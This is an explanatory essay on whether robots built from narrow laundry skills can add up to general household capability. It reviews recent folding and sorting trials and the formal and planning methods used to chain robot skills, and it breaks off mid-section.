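# Can a Chain of Narrow Robot Tasks Add Up to a Generally Capable Robot?

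## What does it mean for narrow tasks to add up to general ability?

Most robots in use today are narrow, meaning that each does one job in a setting that suits it. *Where autonomy works*, a review of robot capabilities by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, gives the example of an industrial arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A household robot would have to do many jobs, such as cleaning, cooking and laundry, in a home that was not arranged to suit it. Engineers can try to train one system on many kinds of work, or they can build a good machine or program for each job and join them together. The second approach is appealing because good narrow machines already exist. Roboticists have not settled whether a system built this way could ever handle housework as a capable person does, or would only do a longer list of separate tasks.

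Laundry is a convenient example because it already seems to divide into separate tasks. Suppose a household buys four machines, one each for sorting, washing, folding and storing, and each machine does only its own task. Every machine has a start condition, the state the clothes must be in before it can begin, and an end condition, the state it leaves them in.

| Subtask | Start condition | End condition | Machine |
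|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Dirty clothes in a basket | Separate piles of whites, darks and wool | An arm and a camera over a table |
| Washing | One pile in the drum, detergent in the drawer, door shut | Clean, dry clothes in the drum | A washer-dryer |
| Folding | One clean garment on a flat surface | A folded garment on a stack | A folding machine |
| Storing | A folded stack with a known owner | The stack in the right drawer | A wheeled cart with an arm |

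The washing machine is the oldest of these parts, and it can do its one job very well because a person handles everything awkward around it: emptying pockets, choosing a programme, loading the drum and pulling out the tangled clothes afterwards. Without that person, the robot has to load the drum. But the table has no row for loading, which falls between "separate piles" and "one pile in the drum" and is easy to miss when listing four subtasks.

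Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University divides the job differently in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), including carrying the basket to the machine, taking the clothes out, hanging them up and ironing them. Neither list is the correct one. Sakib, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same thing when they catalogued building work in *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers*. They found that a task breaks down into smaller tasks, each with its own goal, and that how far to break it down depends on who will do it. The official job descriptions they started from are detailed enough for a human worker, but a robot may need shorter steps. In laundry, for example, "do the whites" is enough for most adults, but a robot may need an instruction like "grip the sock hanging over the rim of the drum".

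### The working vocabulary

Roboticists define "skill" in many ways, but according to *Programming and execution of skill-based human-robot-crane collaborative tasks* (2026), most agree on three layers, with tasks at the top, skills below them and primitive movements at the bottom. Here, a skill is a learned or programmed routine that brings about one kind of change, such as turning a crumpled shirt into a folded one. Sakib and colleagues distinguish a task, which someone sets the robot from outside ("fold these shirts"), from a skill, which is the robot's own capability. A skill can also contain smaller skills. For example, putting away a stack of shirts can be one skill made up of opening a drawer, placing the stack and closing the drawer.

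A narrow skill works only for one kind of task, under conditions fixed in advance. An example is a routine that folds adult T-shirts only if they lie flat and face down on a white table. Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* points out that a T-shirt tossed into a basket lands in a slightly different heap every time. The routine for flat shirts cannot start from any of those heaps.

A skill contains a policy, the rule or network that turns what the robot senses into movements. A folding policy, for example, takes in camera images of the shirt and outputs commands to the arm. One skill can have several policies. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) gives the example of picking up an object. A two-fingered gripper usually grasps the side and a suction gripper usually attaches to the top, but a planner can treat both as "pick".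 Similarly, a laundry robot with fingers and one with suction cups could share the skill of lifting a towel while moving quite differently.

A chain is several skills run one after another to finish a larger job, as when the laundry system sorts, loads, washes, unloads, folds and stores clothes. The handoff is the moment one skill ends and the next must start from the state it left behind. Each skill must end in a state that meets the next skill's start condition, a rule that *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) includes in its account of planning. The washer-dryer leaves a tangle of clothes in a drum, for example, but the folding machine needs a single garment on a flat surface. A start-state gap is a mismatch between the states a skill was trained to start from and the states the previous skill leaves.

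The robot also needs a coordinator to decide which skill runs next. The coordinator can be a fixed list, in which folding always follows washing, or a planner, a program that searches for an order of skills that leads to the goal. It can also be a language model that takes a request such as "I need the blue shirt by six" and moves that shirt up the queue, or a person who presses "fold" and then "store" on a remote control.

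A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Given a picture of a towel and the words "fold the towel", it produces the motion of the arms. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) excludes from its definition any model that only selects from skills trained beforehand. So a network that responds to "fold the towel" by starting a stored folding routine is a coordinator rather than a VLA, even though the two can look the same to an observer.

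Teleoperation means that a person steers the robot remotely, as when an operator in another city folds a household's towels through the robot's hands. Autonomy means working without human help. In its robotics vocabulary, the international standards body ISO (2021) adds that the machine must act on its current state and what it senses. A folding machine is autonomous if it detects a shirt, folds it and takes the next one with nobody present.

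### Three claims about one robot

People who announce that a robot "can do the laundry" may mean very different things. The headline of Digital Trends' *Finally, a humanoid robot that can do the laundry* stands over a story about Figure 02, a humanoid from the Californian company Figure, filling a washer. One step has taken the place of the whole job. A longer jump leads from the whole job to the robot's general ability. Fung makes a cautious version of it in The Conversation, suggesting that a robot able to sort and fold a messy basket, and to recognise when things have gone wrong, may tell us whether general-purpose robot intelligence has arrived. It may, but much depends on how the robot does it. At least three separate claims are in play:

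1. The completion claim: the chain finishes the laundry.
2. The recombination claim: the same skills, rearranged, do household jobs nobody planned for.
3. The competence claim: the robot behaves like a capable person at home, including when things go wrong.

Suppose the household joins its four machines with conveyor belts and a loading arm, and every basket ends up folded in the right drawers. The completion claim is then true. The owner next asks the system to pack a suitcase for three days away. The machines already choose clothes, fold them and place the stack in a container every day, and packing needs much the same work. But the coordinator is a fixed list that ends at the drawers, and the storing arm has no routine for a suitcase. The recombination claim is false because somebody would have to program the new job.

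Recombination means using known skills in an order or setting never shown in training, and it is the main reason to hope that a robot trained on narrow tasks could do more jobs than it has skills. The number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of skills, and ten skills already allow 100,000 different sequences of five steps, if repeats count. Nearly all of those sequences are useless (folding before washing, storing before folding), and many fail at the handoff between skills. If a coordinator could reliably find the few that serve a new purpose, each added skill would make many new jobs possible, but otherwise it would add roughly one. Even with a reliable coordinator, recombination helps only with jobs whose pieces the robot already has, so a robot that can only sort, fold and store could not sew on a button.

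A single wheeled robot with the skills of all four machines and a language model as coordinator could pack the suitcase. It could also box up costumes by size after a school play and set out folded napkins for a dinner, though its builders planned for neither, so the recombination claim is true of this robot. But if the washing machine stopped halfway through a cycle with the door locked and water in the drum, the robot would run its unloading skill, the door would stay shut, and the coordinator would select unloading again. A capable person would read the display, drain the machine, and find the sock that blocked the pump, or else call a repairer and mop the floor in the meantime. That takes some skills that nobody gave the robot, and it takes noticing that the job has changed from getting clothes clean to keeping water off the floor, so the competence claim is false of this robot.

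The competence claim is about general capability in the household, meaning that a robot can do, or quickly learn, a wide and open-ended range of tasks without anyone rebuilding the system. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) arranges similar distinctions as levels, from robots built for a single task, through robots that combine actions from a predefined library of skills, to robots that can handle a broad range of unseen tasks. A robot need not reach these levels in order. For example, it could improvise sensible plans for many kinds of odd jobs and still fail to finish the laundry because it drops every third shirt.

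### Breadth is not autonomy

The range of tasks a robot can do is separate from how much human help it needs. A folding machine that runs all night in a locked room is fully autonomous but very narrow. A humanoid steered by a skilled operator can cook, make beds and water plants in the same afternoon, so it can be broad with almost no autonomy. This distinction matters to anyone buying a robot. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid from 1X, would not work fully autonomously at first and that operators would steer it.

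Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score autonomy and generality separately, each from 0 to 5. They give a Waymo self-driving car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, because it drives without a person but does nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" also grades autonomy separately from breadth and from quality of performance.

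Some scales combine autonomy and range of tasks into one measure. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot learning, ranks robots from level 0, direct teleoperation, to level 5, full autonomy in the open world. At the level for a single predefined task, a person watches and is ready to take over, and the levels above it involve work in several steps. The folding machine in the locked room fits none of these levels because it does a single task unsupervised. The teleoperated humanoid stays at level 0 however many chores it does. The scale is reasonable for its purpose, which is to track how responsibility passes from people to machines, but it cannot show whether narrow skills add up to general ability.

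A human coordinator can also make a robot seem more generally capable than it is, though less visibly. Suppose the robot folds, carries and stores things by itself, while a person watches through its camera and chooses each next skill. The robot may get through a week of unplanned chores, but because the person decides what each situation calls for, the week mainly shows that a capable person can make good use of narrow skills. Any test of the recombination claim has to establish who or what chose the skills.

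### What "human-like" means

"Human-like" here describes what the robot does, not how it looks or works inside. A capable household robot could have wheels and three arms, although ISO (2025), in a draft of its robotics vocabulary, defines a humanoid robot by its body, head and limbs and by "looking and moving like a human". *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, reports the same principle from earlier work on general AI, which judges systems by their performance and capability, whatever process produces them. Wang and Sun, however, include self-awareness among the requirements of their highest level.

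If "human-like" describes conduct, we can judge a chain of separate skills and a single large network by how they handle the same chores and the same flooded floor. If it meant built like a human mind, we could dismiss the chain without testing it.

The three claims need different evidence. To test completion, someone has to run many baskets of a household's real laundry through the system and count how many reach the drawers without human help. Separate videos of sorting, loading and folding are not enough, because they leave out the handoffs between tasks. To test recombination, someone other than the builders should choose the jobs after the set of skills is final. Epoch AI advises against assuming that an ability carries over to new objects, places or tasks unless a demonstration shows it, so even a thousand perfect baskets would not show that the robot can pack a suitcase. Competence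 takes longer to test. Fung's questions are a fair start: whether the robot can deal with an unfamiliar object, whether it can notice its own mistake and recover, and how long it works before a person has to step in. Answering them means leaving the robot in homes it has never been in, long enough for things to go wrong.

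## How much of the laundry can robots do today?

In autumn 2026 the American company Sunday had its mobile robot, Memo, fold clothes over several weeks in 20 homes it had never been in. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reported the results on 4 December. These results make folding the best-documented step of the laundry.

The evidence for the other steps is thinner. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind demonstration of sorting. *Meet the AI-powered robot that can sort, load and run your laundry* (Ryan) covers a launch event where the appliance maker Dreame presented a robot for washing. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) introduces a workplace robot from DYNA Robotics in California. For collecting clothes, the best evidence in Epoch AI's February 2026 review comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

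| Step | Evidence | Setting | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | A robot running Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model put clothes in laundry baskets (Epoch AI) | Homes absent from the training data, according to the company | Autonomous, but often needed more than one try |
| Sort | A robot put white clothes in one bin and colours in another (Parada) | Demonstration video | A person gave the instruction |
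| Load | Taku can load washers, according to DYNA (ABC News) | Workplaces | None, according to DYNA |
| Choose the cycle | Dreame's robot runs a full cycle on Dreame's own machines (Ryan) | Launch event | None, according to Dreame |
| Move to the dryer | Dreame's claim runs from the basket to dry clothes, which implies this step (Ryan) | Launch event | None, according to Dreame |
| Fold | Memo folded 1,860 garments (周) | 20 homes | Remote control for 0.2% of task time |
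| Put away | Memo's work ended at sorted piles (周) | 20 homes | Left to the household |

None of these trials and demonstrations covers the whole job from hamper to drawer. The rows describe different machines in different buildings, and a household that bought all of them would still need someone to carry the clothes from one to the next.

### Memo in 20 homes

Sunday chose the families from a waiting list for its test programme. Memo began folding within 20 minutes of arriving. Each family used an app to say how it wanted its clothes grouped, and Memo sorted more than 20 types of garment into four piles to match. Sunday's model, ACT-2, takes these preferences as input along with the robot's sensor data, so all 20 homes used the same model with no extra training for any of them. But Sunday updated the robots' software about once a week, so the system changed somewhat during the trial.

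Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding missions, or about 15 per mission. Sunday recorded no hardware failures. The robot worked without remote control for 99.8% of the task time, and operator interventions averaged less than three minutes.

The 99.8% is a share of time, not the share of missions that Memo finished unaided, which 周 does not give. An earlier test, in which Memo averaged 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment, allows a rough estimate. At that speed, 1,860 garments take about 72 hours, and 0.2% of that is about nine minutes. This could be three interventions of just under three minutes each, or four seconds of help in every one of the 121 missions. The first possibility fits the stated average much better, so nearly all the missions probably ran without an operator.

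However, the percentage reflects only help given by remote control, so it would not change if a child picked up a dropped shirt or a parent moved the basket closer. It also does not measure the quality of the work, since a robot can spend as long on a bad fold as on a good one.

The earlier test, which Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) describes in detail, is better evidence of quality. In July the company published 785 attempts at folding single garments in unfamiliar homes. Memo had to pick each garment from a basket or a pile, fold it and add it to a stack. It succeeded 778 times, or 99.1%. At that rate, about one 15-garment basket in eight would contain a failed fold. One annotator graded each attempt out of five stars, and a second reviewed the grade. Folds lost one star for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line, and 98.3% of completed folds earned four or five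 stars.

The July test left out socks, bras, underwear and accessories because people normally pair, sort or hang them. That is fair for a test of folding, but these items make up a good part of an ordinary family's laundry. Memo is also slow. It would take about 35 minutes to fold fifteen garments, while a dry cleaner cited by Michigan Public (2022) said a person needs about 20 minutes to fold an average load. Few owners will mind if they can do something else while it works.

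Sunday says its robot doesn't need training in each home because of pretraining, a first stage in which the model learns from a large and varied set of recordings of people. The company gave copies of the model different amounts of pretraining, followed by the same final training on folding. It then tested them in familiar and unfamiliar settings, running 50 trials for each success rate. The copy with no pretraining succeeded 96% of the time in familiar settings and 14% in unfamiliar ones. With about an eighth of the pretraining data, the success rate in unfamiliar settings rose to 90%, and with all of it the model succeeded every time in both. Pretraining made a narrow skill work in a much wider range of conditions, but the skill was still folding.

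The trial covered only the steps between clean clothes and finished piles. A person started the missions, usually by voice, and so decided when there was something to fold. When Sunday announced the results on X, one commenter asked whether folding was the robot's only skill, and whether it could iron, make the bed and put the clothes away.

### Why so many companies start with folding

Cloth is hard for robots because it has no fixed shape. A robot can describe where a mug is by its position and the way it is turned. But a shirt can bend at almost any point, so two heaps made from the same shirt may have hardly any visible features in common. Much of the shirt is also hidden under itself. The robot may see only a strip of blue cotton and have to work out whether it belongs to a sleeve or a hem. Pulling on that strip also moves the rest of the shirt, which makes the robot's earlier view out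 of date.

Blouses had the lowest success rate in the July test, 94.7%, though Memo attempted only 19 and failed on one. Sunday suspects that light, floppy material offers few stable edges to grasp and line up.

Folding is also an attractive first task for a robot. In 凤凰网's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), the roboticist Ayanna Howard points out that a robot that drops a garment usually damages nothing. Matei Ciocarlie, a mechanical engineer at Columbia University, calls the home the ultimate unstructured environment, with furniture, pets and children in the way. A folding robot can avoid most of these obstacles by staying in one spot while a person brings it the clothes.

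Folding is difficult for a robot's hands but fairly easy in most other respects. A company can automate it separately from the rest of the laundry, leaving people in the house to bring the basket and take away the stacks. Good results on folding are therefore weak evidence about how well robots can do the steps before and after it.

### Other folding robots at home and at work

Another American company, Weave Robotics, sells folding robots for homes. Its first, Isaac 0, stands at a table. According to *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026), it folds common garments in 30 to 90 minutes, and remote staff correct its mistakes when it gets stuck. Weave has shipped it to homes and businesses in California.

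*Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (Popa, 2026) describes Isaac 0's successor as a wheeled robot without fingers that folds laundry, tidies up and costs $7,999. New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties* adds that Isaac 1 can make beds and straighten cushions, and that Weave aimed to begin shipping it in autumn 2026. Isaac 1 may need a remote operator to finish a job. Weave claimed more than 2,000 hours of folding for Isaac 0's customers, but that total does not show how many of those hours involved an operator, so it cannot be compared with Memo's 99.8%.

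Robots in commercial laundries have folded far more items, but simpler ones. Epoch AI describes a 24-hour run in which DYNA's model folded over 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. DYNA's robots then folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. In December 2026, the French company Gobano Robotics announced that its robot had folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without human help, with a 99.5% success rate (Nikitas, 2026, *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*).

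These percentages are close to Memo's 99.1% in July, but the tasks differ. A hotel towel is a rectangle of known size, and it arrives at the same table all day. Sunday argues that a success rate means little unless the tester also states the range of objects and places it covers and how much extra work each new site requires. By that standard, Memo's result is broader, while DYNA's is better evidence that a robot can work for long periods.

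In October 2026, DYNA previewed Taku, a robot meant to do more than fold towels. The company told ABC News that Taku can also load washers, chop vegetables and stock shelves, and that it performs whole workflows on its own. DYNA says hotels, restaurants and laundromats already use its technology. The announcement included no success rates, and it concerned workplaces, where staff can arrange the room to suit the robot.

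In February, before most of these results, Epoch AI rated basic laundry folding as "validated in lab", the middle of its five grades, meaning that robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings with reasonable reliability. Physical Intelligence, for example, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. A robot also took about twenty times as long as a person on an inside-out T-shirt. The next grade, "pilot deployment", requires real use in a limited area or for a limited purpose. Memo's weeks in 20 homes seem to meet that requirement for folding.

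### Before and after the folding

Epoch AI gave the same middle grade to bedroom tidying, which includes picking up dirty clothes. The π0.5 robot often missed on its first try, and the humanoids that Google DeepMind showed in July 2026 have a similar problem. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system in which a planning model breaks a request into steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the body. In one demonstration, the humanoid Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up a watering can and placed it in a green bin on a bottom shelf. The system can also tidy a cluttered room and carry out tasks lasting several minutes.

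Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports, using DeepMind's own figures, that Apollo succeeded 76.3% of the time when picking objects from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor, where many dirty clothes are. At the floor rate, a robot that can notice a miss and try again would need a little over two attempts per sock on average, which is tolerable because a failed grasp does no harm to a sock.

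It is less clear whether the same system can do laundry. Park (2026) says in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 Can Now Do Your Chores* that the demonstration videos include folding in controlled settings, but DeepMind's announcement does not mention it. The sorting demonstration from the previous year is firmer evidence. When asked to sort laundry by colour, the robot worked out that white clothes belonged in the white bin and everything else in the black one, then planned each movement, such as pulling a red sweater closer before lifting it. Sorting for a real wash also requires finding things that colour doesn't identify, such as a wool jumper that would shrink or a tissue in a pocket.

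Robots have the weakest record at loading and running the machine. Figure's humanoid Figure 02 filled a washer. According to Epoch AI, Figure also has a robot that can load a dishwasher, add detergent and start a cycle, but the company had not shown this in a new kitchen. The review found few examples of robots using other appliances and listed unfamiliar control panels among the unsolved problems.

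Dreame's approach is to sell its robot with a matching washer and dryer, so the robot does not have to learn to operate other makers' machines. The robot uses cameras and touch to recognise fabrics and adjust its grip. Designing it for one set of appliances is sensible engineering, but it keeps the skill narrow. Ryan reports the company's description of the system and no trial results, so the claim is weak evidence until it is tested.

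Some indirect evidence suggests that robots can put clothes away. Physical Intelligence's robots have stored kitchen items in cabinets and drawers, which involves similar movements. But a folded stack can topple on the way, and the robot has to identify which drawer belongs to each person.

### Earlier machines

In 2010 a PR2, a two-armed research robot, folded 50 unfamiliar towels at the University of California, Berkeley, taking about 25 minutes on each. Its method relied on finding a towel's corners, so it did not carry over directly to shirts. By 2022 researchers at Berkeley and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had built SpeedFolding, a system that folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour. Michigan Public reported that it succeeded 93% of the time and that earlier systems had typically folded three to six garments an hour. Memo folds roughly 26 an hour, so it is no faster than SpeedFolding.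 Since 2022 robots have improved in reliability and in their ability to work on a bed in a stranger's home, rather than in speed.

Companies had meanwhile tried to sell folding machines as appliances. Panasonic, Daiwa House and the start-up Seven Dreamers began developing Laundroid in 2008. When they unveiled it, *Laundroid the laundry-folding robot will take your (least-favourite) job* (Siegel, 2015) reported the promise that one large machine would wash, dry, sort and fold. Someone would still have had to load that machine and carry the folded clothes to the drawers. Laundroid was offered at $16,000, and the company behind it filed for bankruptcy in 2019. FoldiMate, a folding machine that a person had to feed one garment at a time, appeared repeatedly at the CES electronics show but never reached customers. 凤凰网 attributes the failure of such products to high cost and poor reliability.

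Few households can justify spending $8,000 on folding alone, so the new companies are adding chores. Sunday is teaching its model to vacuum, organise toys, fasten zips and make coffee, but it has not yet tested any of these the way it tested folding.

### Which claim the evidence supports

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the completion claim, that a chain can finish the laundry. Memo provides credible evidence that a robot can fold the garments it accepts in ordinary homes. The evidence for washing comes from company statements. There is hardly any evidence for the handoffs between steps, because in most of these cases a person supplied the clothes and took them away.

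There is little evidence so far for the recombination claim. Isaac 1, Taku and Memo each do, or are learning, several chores, but their makers chose those chores and trained or built the robots for them. This adds to the list of skills but doesn't show that the robots can combine them to do new jobs. Sunday's trial covered only folding, so it could not show whether Memo would manage an unplanned job such as packing the suitcase.

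Sunday reports that Memo retrieves clothes that fall on the floor and carries on when someone disturbs its work, without explicit instruction for those cases. This is a little evidence of competence, since a capable person does the same. But in both examples the job is still to fold the garment, and the robot never has to decide whether something else in the house matters more.

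## How are separate robot skills joined into one job?

To do the laundry from start to finish without a person's help between steps, a robot needs skills that can safely follow one another and an order to run them in. Roboticists have developed several ways to join skills, which differ mainly in who supplies the order and what happens when the job needs a step nobody planned for.

### The three parts of a skill

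A standard formal description of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, used the word "option" for a course of action that lasts for some time, and gave it three parts:

- The initiation set, I, contains the states in which the skill can start.
- The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.
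- The termination condition, β, gives the probability that the skill stops on reaching a given state.

A "state" here includes everything relevant about the robot and its surroundings, such as the position of its arms and the shape of the cloth. Sutton and colleagues give the example of opening a door. The skill can start only where there is a door. Its policy controls reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the skill stops when the door is open.

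For a folding skill, the initiation set might contain every state with one loose shirt on the table. The termination condition would be 1 (certain to stop) once the shirt is folded and 0 while the work is going well. A skill can also stop without succeeding, since the condition should be 1 if the shirt slides to the floor. Otherwise the arms would keep making folding motions over an empty table.

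The initiation set saves engineers a lot of work because the policy only has to cover the states inside it. For example, a routine that docks a robot with its charger doesn't have to work from places where the robot can't see the charger. But the set also makes the skill narrow, since the policy may have no sensible action outside it.

Sutton and colleagues also define what happens when any two skills run in sequence, even if they don't fit together. If the first skill stops in a state outside the second one's initiation set, the robot skips the second. For example, if folding left a shirt in the wrong state, the shirt would stay on the table.

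### When one skill can follow another

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, proved exactly when a robot can be certain of getting through a sequence. Let Z be the set of states in which the robot might begin. Skill A can definitely start if all of Z lies inside A's initiation set. Now let Z₁ be the set of all states in which A might end after starting anywhere in Z. Skill B can definitely follow if and only if

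Z₁ ⊆ I(B)

B must be able to start from every state in which A may end. For a longer chain, the engineer works out where B might end after starting anywhere in Z₁, checks that the next skill's initiation set contains all of those states, and repeats the process through the last skill.

For example, in the job "unload dryer, then fold", the unloading skill takes one shirt from the drum and drops it on the table. The folding skill can start from any heap that contains one shirt, provided both sleeves are the right way out. If every shirt in the drum has its sleeves the right way out and unloading never changes this, folding can start from any of the thousands of different heaps the shirt could land in, so the chain meets the condition.

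Now suppose the owner left one shirt's sleeve inside out. The sleeve is still inside out after the wash, when the unloading skill puts the shirt on the table. Folding cannot start from this state, so the chain fails the condition. One possible end state outside the initiation set is enough to fail it, even if the other 99 shirts are fine. Konidaris and colleagues illustrate the same point with two skills, which they do not count as joined because only some of the end states of one are start states of the other.

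Few households need certainty that a plan will succeed, and the same work includes a probabilistic version that estimates the chance of success. If the robot can't fold one in every hundred shirts it unloads, folding could follow unloading 99% of the time.

The sleeve problem began before the wash, so an engineer who examined only the unloading and folding skills might miss it. Konidaris and colleagues show that checking skills in pairs is enough if each skill ends in the same set of states wherever it started. Many robot movements nearly meet this condition because they home in on a target. Unloading meets it for the shirt's location, since the shirt always ends up on the table, but leaves the sleeves as they were. For skills like this, the engineer has to list the features that change and carry over the rest from the previous step.

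Engineers could close this start-state gap in at least three ways. They could make the unloading skill straighten sleeves, train the folding skill to accept inside-out ones, or add a separate skill that pulls the sleeve through. The extra skill helps only if the coordinator can detect an inside-out sleeve and change the order of the steps.

### Lists written in advance

The simplest coordinator is a list written by a person, such as unload, fold, store. Adding branches turns the list into a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named stages and has a rule for leaving each one. For example, a rule might start the sleeve-pulling skill after unloading if the camera detects an inside-out sleeve, and the folding skill otherwise.

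A list like this is easy to inspect, and it suits work that hardly varies, such as folding hotel towels. But its author has to think of every branch. If the job needs a step that isn't on the list, the robot either stops or runs the next skill anyway.

Very modern skills can still be run from a fixed list. In *LiLo-VLA*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that receives its sequence of skills in advance and carries out each one in two phases. First, a conventional motion planner moves the robot's hand along a collision-free path to a set position near the object. Then a vision-language-action model grasps or places the object. This model uses only a camera on the wrist, and black rectangles cover the other objects in the image so that clutter affects the movement less.

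This design makes the joining condition easier to meet, because the planner brings the hand to the right place wherever the previous skill left it. The team also started its training examples from slightly wrong hand positions, so each skill can start from a wider range of states. Neither measure changes the state of the object, so neither corrects a shirt that the previous skill left inside out.

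Yang and colleagues tested LiLo-VLA on 21 simulated tasks, and the simulator supplied the exact position of every object. The system completed 69% of its attempts, compared with 28% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 working as a single model. On the longest tasks, which had 9, 10 and 16 skills in a row, LiLo-VLA completed 44% of its attempts and π0.5 completed none.

The researchers used six shorter tasks to test whether the systems could follow a new order. π0.5 succeeded 83% of the time in the order it had learned from full demonstrations, but never after the researchers rearranged the steps. It often repeated the old sequence despite the new instructions. LiLo-VLA succeeded 78% of the time in the original order and 85% in the new one. LiLo-VLA's result is good evidence that separate skills can work in an order absent from training, which is part of the recombination claim, although a person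 chose the new order.

In trials with a real arm, LiLo-VLA completed 85% of its attempts at eight tasks, each four to eight skills long. On an eight-skill task with the order changed, it succeeded in three of five attempts. A person judged after every skill whether it had worked, so these results do not measure how well the system would run on its own.

That check matters because LiLo-VLA depends heavily on repeating failed steps. Without its recovery rules, its success rate in simulation fell from 69% to 8%. If the robot fails to pick something up, it locates the object again and retries. If a step fails when the robot should be holding something, the program treats the object as dropped and returns to the last picking step. With the inside-out shirt, the robot could try folding again or pick the shirt up again, but the sleeve would stay as it was because LiLo-VLA cannot add a step to its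 list.

### Planning from preconditions and effects

A planner can work out the order itself if it has a description of each skill. The description states the skill's preconditions, the facts that must be true before it runs, and its effects, the facts that it makes true or false. This approach goes back to STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. In the example from Konidaris and colleagues, opening a door requires the door to be closed and unlocked, and afterwards it is no longer closed. An engineer could describe the end of the laundry in the same way:

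| Skill | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Unload | Shirt in dryer | Shirt on table, no longer in dryer |
| Turn sleeve | Shirt on table, a sleeve inside out | Both sleeves the right way out |
| Fold | Shirt on table, both sleeves the right way out | Shirt folded |
| Store | Folded shirt on table | Shirt in drawer, no longer on table |

Suppose the robot has to put a shirt in a drawer, and the shirt is in the dryer with one sleeve inside out. The shirt must be folded before it is stored, its sleeves must be the right way out before it is folded, and it must be on the table before a sleeve can be turned. From these requirements, the planner works out the steps without a person having to list them: unload, turn sleeve, fold, store. If both sleeves are already the right way out, it leaves out the second step.

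But somebody had to write the table. If it didn't mention sleeves, the planner would return "unload, fold, store" for both shirts, and the robot would spoil one of them. If it mentioned sleeves but the robot had no skill for turning them, the planner would find no plan, which is a better failure because the owner learns of the problem before the robot starts.

Robots can learn some of these descriptions for themselves. Konidaris and colleagues gave a mobile robot a set of skills and had it learn from its own sensor data which facts mattered for planning. One was whether a cupboard door was open, because the robot could not pick up the bottle inside when the door was closed. In *Learning composable models of parameterized skills*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017) worked on learning the preconditions and effects of new skills so that a robot can combine those skills with the ones it already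 has. They hoped for a "combinatorial explosion" in what the robot can do.

In some recent systems, a language model proposes the order of skills and a planner's rules check it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one such system, *MoMaStage*, for indoor mobile robots. People first draw a graph by hand, in which points are skills and arrows show which skill can follow which. The skills' preconditions and effects cover only three facts: which part of the room the robot is in, what its left gripper holds and what its right gripper holds.

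A model that takes images and text proposes a route through the graph. A checking program then goes through this plan step by step and updates the three facts. If the plan has the robot pick up a plate with a gripper that is already full, the program sends back the step and the fact that caused the conflict. The model corrects that part, and the program checks the plan again.

Checking greatly improved the plans. In simulated household jobs of 12 to 20 steps, 96% to 100% of MoMaStage's plans matched the correct sequence, compared with 1% to 35% for three other methods using the same model. In one test with a small model, 38% of the first proposals for a grocery job were valid, and all were valid after checking and repair.

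A valid plan is still a long way from a finished job. One simulated task was to tidy a house in 20 steps. Li and colleagues measured how many attempts got through the early steps without an unrecovered failure, and compared MoMaStage with a correct list that a person had written:

| Steps completed | Person's fixed list | MoMaStage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.3% | 47.0% |
| 8 | 15.0% | 21.0% |
| 12 | 3.7% | 8.3% |
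| 16 | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Both columns fall steeply, although the order was nearly always right. In this task, 80% of MoMaStage's failures came from excessive contact force, which the researchers link to simulator faults. Their rules ended an attempt as soon as this happened, so the table probably understates how much recovery can help.

The system did much better on a real two-armed robot in a space three metres square. It completed 90% of easy jobs, which averaged five steps, and 80% of medium jobs, which averaged eleven. On the hard job, which averaged 17 steps, it succeeded in six out of ten attempts. The person's fixed list failed every attempt at the hard job by step 16. Every MoMaStage plan was valid, so its failures were physical, such as an object ending up out of reach.

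MoMaStage can also add steps in the middle of a job. The real robot had 16 main skills and 22 small recovery movements, such as opening a gripper or pulling back an arm. After a failed grasp, the model can insert some of these movements and continue with the original plan. But people prepared all 38, and the graph has no way to represent a sleeve. Li and colleagues' system reports a problem as unrecoverable if its three facts cannot describe it, so the owner would have to deal with the shirt.

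### Working backwards from the goal

Engineers can also work backward from the end of the job, designing each skill to finish where the next can start. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999) did this in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* with a robot arm that juggles a ping-pong ball on a flat paddle. The robot had to control a thrown ball, bounce it over a beam and bring it to rest at a chosen point.

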